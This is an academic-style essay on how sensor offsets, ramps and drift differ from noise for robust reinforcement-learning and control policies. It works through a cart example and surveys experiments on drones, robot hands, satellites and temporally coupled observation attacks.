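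These differences are clear to someone who can measure the cart's true position, but less clear from the sensor readings alone. Suppose the sensor has a constant offset $b$. After an action $a$, the next reading is still $o + a$, so the cart seems to move normally. But the reward, $-s^2$, equals $-(o-b)^2$, so an agent that took its readings for true positions would conclude that the target had moved to $b$. With a ramp, where the offset grows by $k$ each step, the next reading is $o + a + k$, as if a steady wind were also pushing the cart. The definition avoids this ambiguity because it refers to the true state.

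It also assumes that the reward depends on the true state, but some machines calculate their reward from their sensor readings. A cart that did so would use $-o^2$ as its reward. Its goal would still be to reach the target, but because of the sensor's error it would receive the maximum reward while standing 1 cm away.

The agent may also start to visit different states while the sensor stays accurate. If a cart that used to start at 8 cm now starts at 40 cm, the readings are unfamiliar but correct. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for classifiers. A *virtual drift* exposes the model to new inputs without changing the right answers for old ones, whereas a *real drift* changes the right answers for inputs the model has already seen.

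By analogy, the cart that starts further away faces a virtual drift, and what it learned near the target still holds. An offset of 1 cm is closer to a real drift, because when the reading is 5 cm, the cart now has to move −4 cm to reach the target instead of −5 cm.

### Hard cases

Suppose a policy is trained with a perturbation set of radius 1 cm, and its sensor then develops a constant offset of 0.5 cm. The observation function has drifted, changing once between training and deployment, but every reading still lies within the perturbation set. Both can be true because the set limits the size of the error at each step, while drift is a change in the observation function over time.

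An attacker can cause drift. If the attacker may falsify the cart's reading by at most 1 cm and change the error by at most 0.1 cm per step, the result is a temporally coupled perturbation. For the first ten steps, it can be identical to the error of a sensor that creeps by 0.1 cm per step. Both count as drift because the definition does not depend on intent. However, an attacker who watches the agent can respond to its actions, unlike heat. The two errors also diverge after ten steps, when the attacker reaches the 1 cm limit and the sensor keeps creeping. The attacker in the proofs of Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead follows a fixed rule for each state, which amounts to a new observation function that then stays the same.

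Sensors that fail and recover are harder to classify. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia et al., 2026) groups sensor drift, outright failure and accumulating noise together as causes of distribution shift. Suppose, though, that a working sensor has a 5% chance of failing at each step and a failed one has a 25% chance of recovering. Outages last four steps on average, and the sensor is down a sixth of the time in the long run. If the training data contained the same outages, this is an ordinary POMDP in which the sensor's condition is hidden, not drift, because the statistics haven't changed. *MEMBOT* (2025), a method for robots with intermittent sensing, uses a learned memory to estimate the hidden state. If an aging cable raises the chance of failure from 5% to 10%, the sensor does drift.

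The statistics of a sensor's offset can change even when the offset follows a fixed rule. Suppose the cart's offset moves up or down by 0.1 cm at random at every step. The typical offset is 1 cm after 100 steps and 10 cm after 10,000, so this sensor drifts. Chandak and colleagues' "higher-order stationarity" allows a policy's returns to change as long as the way they change is fixed. It is therefore a weaker condition than constant statistics.

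A robot whose calibration each morning leaves a new random offset, always drawn from the same distribution, is a borderline case. Over many days, the offset's statistics are constant and Chandak's condition of independent starts from a fixed distribution holds, so the process driving the offset is stationary. Within any one day, however, the offset stays fixed, and a policy trained without such offsets has no experience of it.

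Moving a sensor can cause anything from a simple offset to a complete change of input. If somebody slides the cart's position sensor 3 cm along the track, its readings shift by 3 cm. If somebody moves a camera to the other side of the room, no fixed offset describes the change, and the new view may hide things that used to be visible. Both fit the definition of drift as long as the move doesn't affect the machine's weight or balance. Adding or removing a sensor also changes the number of readings. In *Learning to Reuse Policies in State Evolvable Environments*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues study policies whose inputs change because of maintenance or upgrades. When a sensor is missing, their method reconstructs its readings so the old policy can keep working. Subtracting an offset would not help in that case, and Ada and colleagues list their own method's restriction to additive errors as a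 limitation.

### Persistence and growth

Two properties of an error are particularly important for a policy, and an error can have either one without the other. An error is *persistent* if it keeps roughly the same size and direction long enough to matter to the task, so averaging recent readings does not remove it. It *grows without bound* if it eventually exceeds any radius one might have chosen in training.

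| Error | Persistent | Grows without bound |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise with a constant spread | No | No |
| Constant offset | Yes | No |
| Nuchkrua and Boonto's measurement matrix | Yes | No, it levels off |
| Zero-mean noise with an ever-increasing spread | No | Yes |
| Ramp | Yes | Yes |

A persistent error can disable a policy even if it doesn't grow. Lemmel and colleagues added a constant 0.1 to one reading of a simulated four-legged robot, the angle between its body and its front left leg, as might happen after a hard impact. None of the policies could walk with this error unless they continued to learn. For a simulated running robot, the researchers instead added zero-mean noise to two readings and steadily raised its standard deviation to 0.1. This error grows until the noise reaches its maximum, but it isn't persistent, although the researchers call it a "shift" in one figure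 caption.

Every sensor on a physical machine has a limited range, so its error is bounded. But an offset that stops growing at 5 cm is still well outside the perturbation set of a policy trained with a perturbation radius of 1 cm.

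## Whether a worst-case guarantee already covers drift

An offset of 0.5 cm would lie inside that policy's perturbation set, which suggests an objection to treating drift as a separate problem. The worst-case value is the return a policy earns against the most harmful readings in the set. A sensor that drifts within the set produces only readings the adversary could have chosen, so drift from heat and wear cannot do more damage than the adversary. A policy with a good worst-case value should therefore already be safe from drift.

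This reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the drift stays inside the set, that training found the true worst case, and that the guaranteed value is high enough to be useful.

### A drifting sensor as an adversary

A constant offset $b$ no larger than the radius fits the definition of an adversary, because the rule $\nu(s) = s + b$ depends only on the current state. A growing offset does not fit, because Zhang and colleagues assume in their proofs that the adversary does not change over time, but the bound still holds for it. Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest expected return over $k$ steps that any readings in the set can cause. Applying the Bellman equation for the worst-case value $k$ times, starting from zero, gives $W_k(s)$. At each step, the minimum in that equation covers every reading in $B(s)$, including the drifting sensor's, whether that reading depends on the state, the time or the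 full history. The policy's expected return over $k$ steps is therefore at least $W_k(s)$, which approaches the worst-case value as $k$ grows. The same argument works for a policy with memory if $s$ also includes the contents of the memory.

For the cart, an offset can reach the worst-case bound exactly. With a radius of 1 cm and a start at 1 cm, the worst-case value was −10. An offset of −1 cm makes the sensor read 0 at the start, so the cart never moves and earns −10. An offset of −0.5 cm gives −3.73, and one of +1 cm gives −7.89.

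### How long the drift stays inside the set

Suppose the cart's policy has a guarantee for a radius of 0.1 m, and its sensor drifts by 1 mm per hour after a perfect calibration. The error reaches the radius after 100 hours, and the guarantee no longer applies after that. The policy may keep working for a while, but the worst-case value is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

A radius of 20 cm would cover the drift for 200 hours, but the guarantee would be weaker. For a cart that starts on target and uses $a = -o/2$, the worst-case value is about $-7.65\,\epsilon^2$, with $\epsilon$ in centimetres, so it falls from −765 at a radius of 10 cm to about −3,060 at 20 cm. Training cannot remove this problem, because any memoryless policy that keeps the cart still at a reading of 0 will also keep it still 20 cm from the target if the sensor reads 0 there.

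An agent with memory can do better by ruling out some of the positions within the radius. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies an agent that keeps a list of possible true states. After each reading, the agent discards states too far from it, and after each action, it works out where the remaining states could have led. It then chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome across the list. On a small grid, the list rarely shrank to a single state, and the agent was too cautious when there was no attacker.

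A constant offset is particularly difficult for this method. With a radius of 10 cm and a reading of 5 cm, the cart is somewhere between −5 and 15 cm. The policy moves it back by 2.5 cm, so it is now between −7.5 and 12.5 cm. If the offset has not changed, the next reading is 2.5 cm, which gives the same range and so does not narrow down the cart's position.

Training for the worst case can also lower the return when the sensors work properly. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained four simulated robots with PPO, with and without the strongest adversary they could find. Training with the adversary lowered the return with correct readings by 32% on Hopper and by 72% on HalfCheetah, where it fell from 5,048 to 1,412. This experiment did not compare larger and smaller radii. But Liang, Sun and colleagues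 (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, varied the radius in tests on Hopper and Humanoid, and the returns of robust agents under attack fell as the radius grew.

Li and colleagues attribute the lost return mainly to good policies being harder to find. Training against the strongest adversary creates many mediocre policies that small changes cannot improve, and in a simple test problem about a third of the starting policies got stuck at one. Their method, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against the readings that most change the policy's action, rather than those that most reduce its return. It achieved a return of 4,837 on HalfCheetah with correct readings.

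This is encouraging for small radii. They also build on a theoretical result that the best robust policy can be the same as the best ordinary policy, but that result assumes that no allowed reading changes the best action. On the cart, every error in the reading changes the best action, so robustness and ordinary performance conflict, and the conflict grows with the radius.

### Slow attacks that the usual attackers missed

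The containment argument applies to the true worst case, but robust training uses the worst case that a search found. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing their learned attacker because a neural network only approximates the best attacker.

Testing a policy with only one attack can badly overestimate its worst-case return. Li and colleagues used six attacks on policies trained with WocaR, the method that estimates the worst case without an attacker. On Hopper, an attack guided by a learned value function reduced the return to 1,171, while a learned attacker called PA-AD reduced it only to 2,124. On Walker2d, PA-AD was the stronger of the two, reducing the return to 1,064, compared with 3,358 under the value-guided attack.

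For drift, the important question is whether the usual search misses slowly changing errors in particular. Liang and colleagues investigated this in 2023 with temporally coupled perturbations. If $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, their attacker has to respect two limits:

$$\lVert e_t \rVert \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert e_{t+1} - e_t \rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to a fifth of the radius. On the cart with a radius of 1 cm, such an attacker would need ten steps to change the error from +1 cm to −1 cm, which an ordinary attacker can do in one. If $\bar\epsilon$ is at least twice the radius, the second limit has no effect.

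Their defence, GRAD, treats training as a game between a group of agents and a group of attackers:

1. Find a mixture of the current agents and a mixture of the current attackers such that neither side gains by changing its own mixture.
2. Train a new agent against the mixture of attackers and add it to the agents.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of agents and add it to the attackers.
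4. Repeat until new members bring almost no improvement.

They prove that this process approaches an equilibrium in problems with a fixed length and a finite number of actions. The robot tasks have continuous actions, so the evidence there is experimental.

The experiments covered five simulated robots, and the researchers trained attackers from scratch against each finished policy. Under coupled attacks on the readings, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. A robot trained with WocaR kept its balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under coupled ones.

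Some of the 45% may come from longer training. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on the other two, while the baselines from the ATLA family, which train against a learned attacker, had 2 million and 10 million. The margin was also smaller in a further test, where the attacker's error had to stay close to the average of its last ten errors:

| Robot | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
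|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR policy with different limits on the change per step. The attack worked well with a limit of 0.02, and the policy's return rose as they loosened the limit. By the containment argument, this could not happen with a perfect search, because an attacker without the limit can also use every slow attack. The attackers with looser limits must have missed harmful errors available to them, so the policy's score against them overstated its worst-case value. The researchers suggest that harmful errors are easier to find among fewer options.

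The result doesn't show that real drift is the worst case for a robot. A limit close to zero weakened the attack, and the "slow" attackers were also much faster than a drifting sensor. If the cart's policy acts ten times per second, a drift of 1 mm per hour takes 3.6 million steps to cross the 10 cm radius, while an attacker that moves a fifth of the radius per step takes five.

Later work has continued in this direction. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, examine tasks in which a robot has to earn reward while keeping down a safety cost, for example for entering a hazardous area. One of their baselines trained against an attacker that maximises this cost at each step. They then tested it against that attacker and against a temporally coupled one:

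| Task | Baseline's cost, attacker from training | Baseline's cost, coupled attacker | TCRL's cost, coupled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The baseline's protection failed to carry over in the two ball tasks but held in the two car tasks. The comparison is not a clean test of slow errors, because the coupled attacker also tries to lower the reward, and its limit on the change per step grows during the attack:

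$$\bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert e_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

After enough steps, the limit may no longer restrict the attacker at all.

Relatively little work studies errors that are correlated over time. *STA* (2026), which tests driving policies that use several kinds of sensor, reports that existing attacks mostly perturb each step independently and that newer work on correlated errors is largely limited to one kind of sensor. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) also studies changes that are linked over time, but in the physics instead of the sensors. Its adversary can change the parameters of the dynamics only slightly at each step, because the usual worst-case assumptions make policies too cautious.

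### When the guaranteed value is too low to help

Even a correct guarantee may promise very little. Li and colleagues report the lowest return of each method under their six attacks, all within the usual radius. Since other attacks might do more harm, the true worst-case values are at most this high:

| Robot | Radius | WocaR, correct readings | WocaR, worst attack | BARPO, correct readings | BARPO, worst attack |
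|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,629 | 1,171 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,226 | 1,064 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 4,723 | 2,270 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 4,069 | 1,830 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

BARPO has the highest worst return of the robust methods on all four robots, but the attacks still reduce its return by 34% to 64%. A drifting sensor may do much less harm than these attacks, but even a 60% loss on Hopper from drift would be consistent with any guarantee the policy could have.

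Proved bounds have a further difficulty with errors that last. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) gives a lower bound for policies that add random noise to their own readings, a technique called smoothing. The bound depends on the attacker's budget for the whole episode. If each reading may be wrong by $\epsilon$ and the episode has $H$ steps, the budget is

$$B = \epsilon\sqrt{H}$$

The guarantee weakens the longer a sensor offset lasts, even if the offset stays the same size. Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 and one sensor has an offset of 0.01. Over 100 steps, the budget needed to cover the offset is 0.1, or one standard deviation. The bound guarantees that the median return with the offset is at least the 16th percentile of returns without it. Over 900 steps, the budget is three standard deviations, and the guaranteed median drops to roughly the lowest return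 in 700 episodes.

### How much sensor error a policy can tolerate

A designer can choose the lowest acceptable return and derive the radius from it, rather than the other way round. If the cart starts on target and must earn at least −30, the formula $-7.65\,\epsilon^2$ allows errors of up to about 2 cm. A sensor that drifts by 1 mm per hour then needs recalibrating after about 20 hours. The guarantee for a radius of 10 cm lasts 100 hours, but for most of that time it allows returns below −30.

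Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, turn this question into a general method, with calibration drift as one of their motivations. They call it the policy observation robustness problem. It starts from a finished policy, a model of the world and a nominal observation function $Z_0(o \mid a, s')$, which gives the probability of reading $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The task is to find the largest $\delta$ such that

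$$V_{Z_0} - V_{Z'} \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } Z' \text{ with } \lvert Z'(o \mid a,s') - Z_0(o \mid a,s') \rvert \le \delta$$

Here $V$ is the policy's expected return, $\Delta$ is the loss the designer will accept, and $\delta$ is a change in probability, not a distance. If a machine identifies faulty parts correctly 90% of the time, a $\delta$ of 0.05 allows any accuracy between 85% and 95%.

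In the *sticky* variant, the observation function may differ from the nominal one but stays the same throughout, like a sensor that was miscalibrated before the start. In the *non-sticky* variant, it may also depend on everything that has happened so far, including how much time has passed, so this variant covers a sensor that drifts during operation. The non-sticky variant gives the adversary more freedom, so its $\delta$ can never be larger than the sticky variant's.

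In one example, a rover measures the texture and grain size of sand to decide whether it can cross a corridor. Small angular grains and large smooth ones are safe, but other combinations are not. If the grains are large and angular, the rover should stay out. However, at one point in its decision process a false reading of "smooth" would send it into the sand, and at another point the correct reading of "angular" would. A history-dependent (non-sticky) adversary can make both readings more likely, while one with a fixed observation function (sticky) cannot. For an acceptable loss of 10%, $\delta$ is 0.1078 in the sticky case and 0.1006 in the non-sticky case.

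The search works because a larger $\delta$ can never improve the worst case. It begins with the range from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the worst loss there is acceptable, it continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. About 24 halvings narrow the range to $10^{-7}$, the precision used in most of the experiments.

Each test requires a worst-case calculation. The policies are finite-state controllers, which have a limited number of memory states. Kraske and colleagues prove that, against such policies, the non-sticky adversary does as well with only the current memory state as with the full history. The calculation therefore runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The sticky variant is harder because the same probabilities have to apply in every memory state, and its running time can grow exponentially.

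The non-sticky results for three standard test problems differ widely:

| Problem | $\delta$ for a 5% loss | $\delta$ for a 25% loss | $\delta$ for an 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: listen, then choose the door without a tiger | 0.0031 | 0.0149 | 0.0469 |
| Baby: decide when to feed a baby from its crying | 0.0268 | 0.1405 | 0.4980 |
| RockSample: find valuable rocks with a noisy sensor | 0.1413 | 0.7063 | 1 |

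In Tiger, changing the accuracy of listening by less than five percentage points can destroy most of the policy's value, while in RockSample no allowed change reduces the value by more than 35%. For each problem, the worst of at least 100,000 random observation functions that stayed fixed over time did as much harm as the history-dependent adversary, so in these problems a fixed error can do as much harm as any changing one.

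The non-sticky variant took 31 minutes on the largest RockSample problem, which had about 1.5 million combined states. The sticky method took almost three and a half hours on a smaller RockSample problem and ran out of memory on the two largest Tiger problems.

The method can also help a designer choose between policies. In a factory example, one policy uses an inspection machine that is 99% accurate, and another compensates for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Under nominal conditions, both accept about one faulty part in 100, but the second policy tolerates far more inaccuracy before its error rate becomes unacceptable.

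The most serious limitation for drift is that any reading with zero probability in the nominal model must keep zero probability. Suppose the cart's sensor reports whole centimetres, and at a true position of 10 cm it reads 9, 10 or 11 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An offset of 1 cm changes the possible readings to 10, 11 and 12. Since 12 was impossible before, this offset lies outside the set for every $\delta$, even $\delta = 1$. A designer could give every reading a small probability in the nominal model, but the offset would still raise the probability of reading 11 from about 0.1 to about 0.8. A guarantee would then need a $\delta$ of about 0.7. In the three test problems, that would cover the offset only in RockSample, at a loss of up to 25%.

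## Why a lasting offset does more harm than noise of the same size

A perturbation set with a radius of 1 cm includes both random errors of up to 1 cm and a constant offset of 1 cm. A memoryless policy performs much better under the random errors, and the cart example quantifies the difference.

### Noise, offset and ramp on the cart

Let the policy move the cart back by a fraction $k$ of the reported position, so that $a = -ko$. Until now $k$ has mostly been 0.5. If the reading at step $t$ is wrong by $e_t$, the position follows

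$$s_{t+1} = s_t - k(s_t + e_t) = (1-k)\,s_t - k\,e_t$$

Suppose first that the errors are independent zero-mean noise with a variance of $\sigma^2$. In the long run, the variance $V$ of the position no longer changes from step to step, so

$$V = (1-k)^2 V + k^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad V = \frac{k}{2-k}\,\sigma^2$$

This is $\sigma^2/3$ at $k = 0.5$ and about $0.053\,\sigma^2$ at $k = 0.1$. With noise of 1 cm, the cart is typically 0.58 cm from the target in the first case and 0.23 cm in the second. When $k$ is smaller, the cart's position reflects more readings, so their errors cancel better.

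With a constant offset $b$, the cart comes to rest where $s = (1-k)s - kb$, which means $s = -b$, the point where the sensor reads zero. This point doesn't depend on the fraction $k$, so a bold policy and a cautious one differ only in how long they take to reach it.

If the offset $b_t$ grows by $r$ per step, the cart settles into following it at a fixed distance:

$$s_t = -b_t + \frac{r}{k}$$

With a drift of 0.1 cm per step, the offset is 10 cm after 100 steps, and the cart is at −9.8 cm with $k = 0.5$ and −9 cm with $k = 0.1$. The cautious policy lags further behind the drift, which is a small advantage here, but its error grows just as fast.

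To see how training on noise would affect $k$, suppose each episode starts at 8 cm and lasts 1,000 steps, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances from the target. In the last column, the offset is +1 cm in half of the episodes and −1 cm in the others.

| $k$ | Correct readings | Noise of 1 cm | Offset of 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1,063 | 1,063 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 418 | 1,083 |
| 0.22 | 163 | 287 | 1,157 |
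| 0.1 | 337 | 389 | 1,322 |

At $k = 1$, the noise and the offset cause the same loss. Training on the noise would lower $k$ to about 0.22, where the loss under noise reaches its minimum, 73% lower than at $k = 1$. The same change raises the loss under the offset by 9%, because the cart takes longer to arrive and still stops in the same wrong place. Using memory only to average readings has the same limitation, because the mean of 100 readings has a tenth of the noise of a single reading but the same offset.

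### Integral control removes the wrong error

Integral action is control engineers' standard way to correct for constant disturbances. *Physical AI* (2026) explains it with a robot driving up a slope. If the motor's force is proportional to the gap between the desired and the actual speed, the robot always climbs too slowly, because it needs a gap to produce the force that balances gravity. Integral action adds up the gap over time and applies a force proportional to the sum, which keeps growing until the gap is gone. In a worked case in MIT's *Introducing Integral-Based Control* (2025), a vehicle must keep a set distance while a steady wind pushes it sideways. Integral action brings the distance error to zero and leaves the vehicle pointing slightly into the wind.

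On the cart, a wind of 0.1 cm per step leaves the policy with $k = 0.5$ standing 0.2 cm from the target. An integral term adds up the readings and uses the sum $q$ in the action:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + o_t, \qquad a_t = -k\,o_t - k_i\,q_t$$

The sum stops changing only when the reading is zero. With a correct sensor, the cart is then exactly on target despite the wind. But if the sensor has an offset of 1 cm, a reading of zero means a true position of −1 cm. Without the integral term, the wind would have held this cart at −0.8 cm, so the term makes the error slightly larger here. The integral term also removes the lag $r/k$ behind a ramp, because a ramp affects the readings the same way wind does, so the cart follows the sensor's drift exactly.

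This is a general property of feedback. MIT's *Principles of Automatic Control* distinguishes the error the controller perceives from the actual error. It defines a sensitivity $S$, which must be small for good tracking of a target, and a complementary sensitivity $T$, which must be small if sensor errors are not to reach the true position. The two always satisfy

$$S + T = 1$$

so no controller can make both small for the same kind of signal. As Stanford's lecture on integral action puts it, the gain of the loop is infinite for constant signals. That makes $S = 0$ and $T = 1$, and a constant sensor offset passes through whole. Stanford also notes that some machines have integration built in, such as a motor whose angle adds up its speed. The cart is one of them, since its position is the sum of its moves, and this is why it ended at $-b$ even without an integral term.

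Lanari's *Performance* describes the usual solution, which is to separate signals by frequency so that the controller follows the slowly changing target and suppresses the fast-changing noise. On the cart with $k = 0.5$, an error that flips between +1 and −1 cm at every step moves the cart by only a third of a centimetre. This method can't remove drift, because drift changes as slowly as the signals the controller is supposed to follow.

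### Small action errors that add up

Smoothness penalties such as SA-PPO's keep a false reading from changing the action much. An idealised version of what they aim for is a limit $L$ on the policy's slope:

$$\lvert \pi(o) - \pi(s) \rvert \le L\,\lvert o - s \rvert$$

If a policy has Lipschitz constant $L$, a reading that is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ changes the action by at most $L\epsilon$. This bound is useful for a single step, but it is the same whether or not the next error has the same sign. Over $n$ steps, action errors of one sign can add up to $nL\epsilon$, while independent, zero-mean errors of typical size $L\sigma$ add up to about $\sqrt{n}\,L\sigma$. With $L = 0.1$ and sensor errors of 1 cm, the total after 100 steps is up to 10 cm if the errors share a sign and about 1 cm if they are independent.

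The cart never gets to 10 cm, because its own movement changes the reading. With $k = 0.1$ and an offset of 1 cm, it starts on target and has moved 0.41 cm after five steps, compared with a typical 0.19 cm under noise. It then slows down as the reading approaches zero, and stops at 1 cm. If the policy cannot sense the quantity that accumulates, the accumulation does not stop. For example, a cart might have only a speedometer, which reads 0.1 cm per step too high. A policy that keeps the reading at zero lets this cart roll backwards by 0.1 cm at every step, so it is 10 cm away after 100 steps. Speedometer noise of the same size would leave it about 1 cm away.

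A controller has to add up gyroscope and accelerometer readings over time to get an angle or a speed. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) models the sensors on a small aircraft and finds that the slowly drifting part of the offset dominates the long-run error, both in the raw readings and in their sums.

Error can grow faster than in proportion to $n$. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) cites a result that, even if the physical system is stable, a smooth policy imitating an expert can have an error in operation that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. That result assumes correct observations, so a drifting sensor would add further error.

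### A drone that tolerates metres of noise and centimetres of offset

Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) varied noise and offset separately in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*. Their simulated drone flies at a constant height past up to three obstacles to a target. It observes its distances to the target and to the nearest obstacle, both calculated from an estimate of its own position, so an error in that estimate shifts both. A flight succeeds if the drone comes within 0.1 m of the target within the time limit and without a collision.

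They trained three policies with PPO for 5 million steps each. The first trained on correct positions, the second on positions with zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the third on positions with noise of 1.0 m. The tests covered offsets from 0 to 0.3 m in 1 cm steps and noise from 0 to 3.0 m in 10 cm steps, with 1,000 flights for each combination.

With correct readings, the first policy succeeded in about 60% of flights and the second in about 72%. The third almost always failed unless its readings were noisy, and never did much better than 50%. Noise alone brought the first policy's success rate close to zero at 2 m. The second policy's success rate peaked at 76% with 0.5 m of noise and was still 56% at 3 m. A filter that smooths the position estimate kept the second policy's success rate around 70% at every noise level.

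Offsets did much more harm than noise of the same size. The first policy's success rate fell to zero at an offset of about 0.16 m. The second policy's success rate held steady up to 0.11 m, so training on a little noise gave it some tolerance, but at 0.12 m it dropped to about 35%. A policy that could work with 3 m of noise lost half of its success rate to an offset one twenty-fifth as large. The filters did not help against a pure offset.

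Then comes the odd result. With the offset still at 0.12 m, adding noise of 0.1 m to the readings raised the second policy's success rate from 35% to over 70%. For the first policy, an offset of 0.2 m meant no successes at all, and adding noise of 1.2 m raised the rate to over 40%. Joshi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real drone the size of a hand, five flights per condition:

| Offset | Noise | Trained without noise | Trained with 0.1 m noise |
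|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 m | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.15 m | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.15 m | 0.8 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.15 m | 1.3 m | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the policies' robustness to noise, but the success criterion probably matters too. An offset of 0.12 m in both horizontal directions puts the apparent target 0.17 m from the real one, outside the circle that counts as success. Noise makes the drone wander around the wrong spot, and it succeeds if it enters the circle once. On a task where the machine has to stay at the target, added noise should hurt. The cart's average loss per step with both errors is $b^2 + k\sigma^2/(2-k)$, which increases with $\sigma$. Adding noise is therefore hard to recommend as a general remedy, and the noise level would have to be chosen to suit an unknown offset.

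Like the drone that flies to the wrong place, a humanoid robot trained on zero-mean noise followed a false position estimate in *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026).

### Newer comparisons: a robot hand and a satellite

The drone policies had no memory, but *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a recurrent policy, which could in principle average its observations over time. The policy controls a robot hand that fits two parts together, such as a cap and a marker pen, using the hand's joint angles and a camera's estimate of the parts' positions. In training, the estimated positions had fresh noise of 1 cm at every step. The tests used either noise of up to 3 cm or a constant offset of up to 3 cm on top of the ordinary noise.

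On the marker task, the policy's reward was 1,280 in the study's main test, 964 with 3 cm of noise, and 671 with a 3 cm offset. A policy trained without information about the parts' positions received 338, so even the shifted estimates helped. On a second task, assembling a syringe, Pei and colleagues found the policy considerably robust to noise of up to 3 cm, but the larger offsets reduced its reward below that of the policy trained without object positions.

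The contrast is starker in a satellite experiment, where each policy was trained on the same kind of error it was tested on. In *Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control under Unknown Perturbations*, Zhang, Peng and Bai (2025) trained a separate agent for each kind of error to turn an antenna to within 10° of a target and keep it there. With gyroscope noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1° per second, the antenna was on target 98.6% of the time. Another agent, trained with a constant gyroscope offset drawn anew for each episode with the same standard deviation, failed to control the satellite.

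The agents also had trouble with gyroscope drift, coping only with the slowest of three rates. At the next rate, ten times faster, the typical offset would be about 0.07° per second after 5,000 seconds, the longest test mentioned. That is still less than the noise the first agent had handled.

The researchers' explanation is that an agent gets a new noise value at every step but a new offset only once per episode, so it had seen too few offsets to learn from. This may be part of it, and more training might have helped. The policy was also a simple network without recurrent memory, which limits what it could have learned about an offset from earlier readings. Agents did learn to handle an attitude sensor misaligned by 15° to 21° about each axis, but that error was the same in every episode, so the observation function was the same in training and testing.

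There is less evidence on how the duration of an error matters. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) tested a learned heating and cooling controller with faults of increasing length. In one zone of a four-zone building, the temperature was outside the comfortable range 1.4% of the time without faults, 9.3% with faults lasting one step, 24.5% with two steps and 43.2% with five. Time outside the range more than doubled when faults lasted two steps instead of one, but longer faults also mean more wrong readings, so the figures do not isolate the effect of persistence.

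### When a policy can do without the sensor

Noise training can protect a policy completely against lasting errors in one situation, when the policy learns to ignore the faulty sensor. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) trained simulated walking, running and swimming robots with SAC, a standard learning algorithm. They then disturbed the first value in the robots' observations, either by adding noise or by holding the sensor at zero or five. Ordinary SAC policies deteriorated quickly under every disturbance. A version trained with noise of 0.2 on that sensor largely avoided the loss, although its training never included a stuck sensor.

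Noise training did carry over to a lasting error here, but Raffin and colleagues attribute this to the policy having learned to disregard the sensor, which these tasks hardly need. Their comparison controller moves each joint in a fixed rhythm and chooses its movements without observing the robot's state, yet it performed about as well as PPO. On the cart, the equivalent would be $k = 0$, which makes the policy immune to every sensor error but leaves the cart where it started.

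Most policies trained on noise still use the noisy sensor, but rely on it less and on their other inputs more. Malili measured how much less they rely on it and whether this helps against an offset. The policies controlled a simulated robot arm and learned by imitating 200 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm picks up a can. During training, the can's recorded position had independent noise of 6, 12 or 24 mm, while the arm's recorded position was correct.

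The people who recorded the demonstrations steered towards the can, so the arm's position reveals roughly where the can is. A trained policy combines this clue with the noisy reading and gives the reading a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the policy's guess from the arm's position alone. For one type of policy, trained with noise of 12 mm, the guess behaved as if it were accurate to about 7 mm, and $\alpha$ was about 0.25. If the reading in a recorded situation shifts by 10 mm, the policy reacts as though the can had moved by only 2.5 mm.

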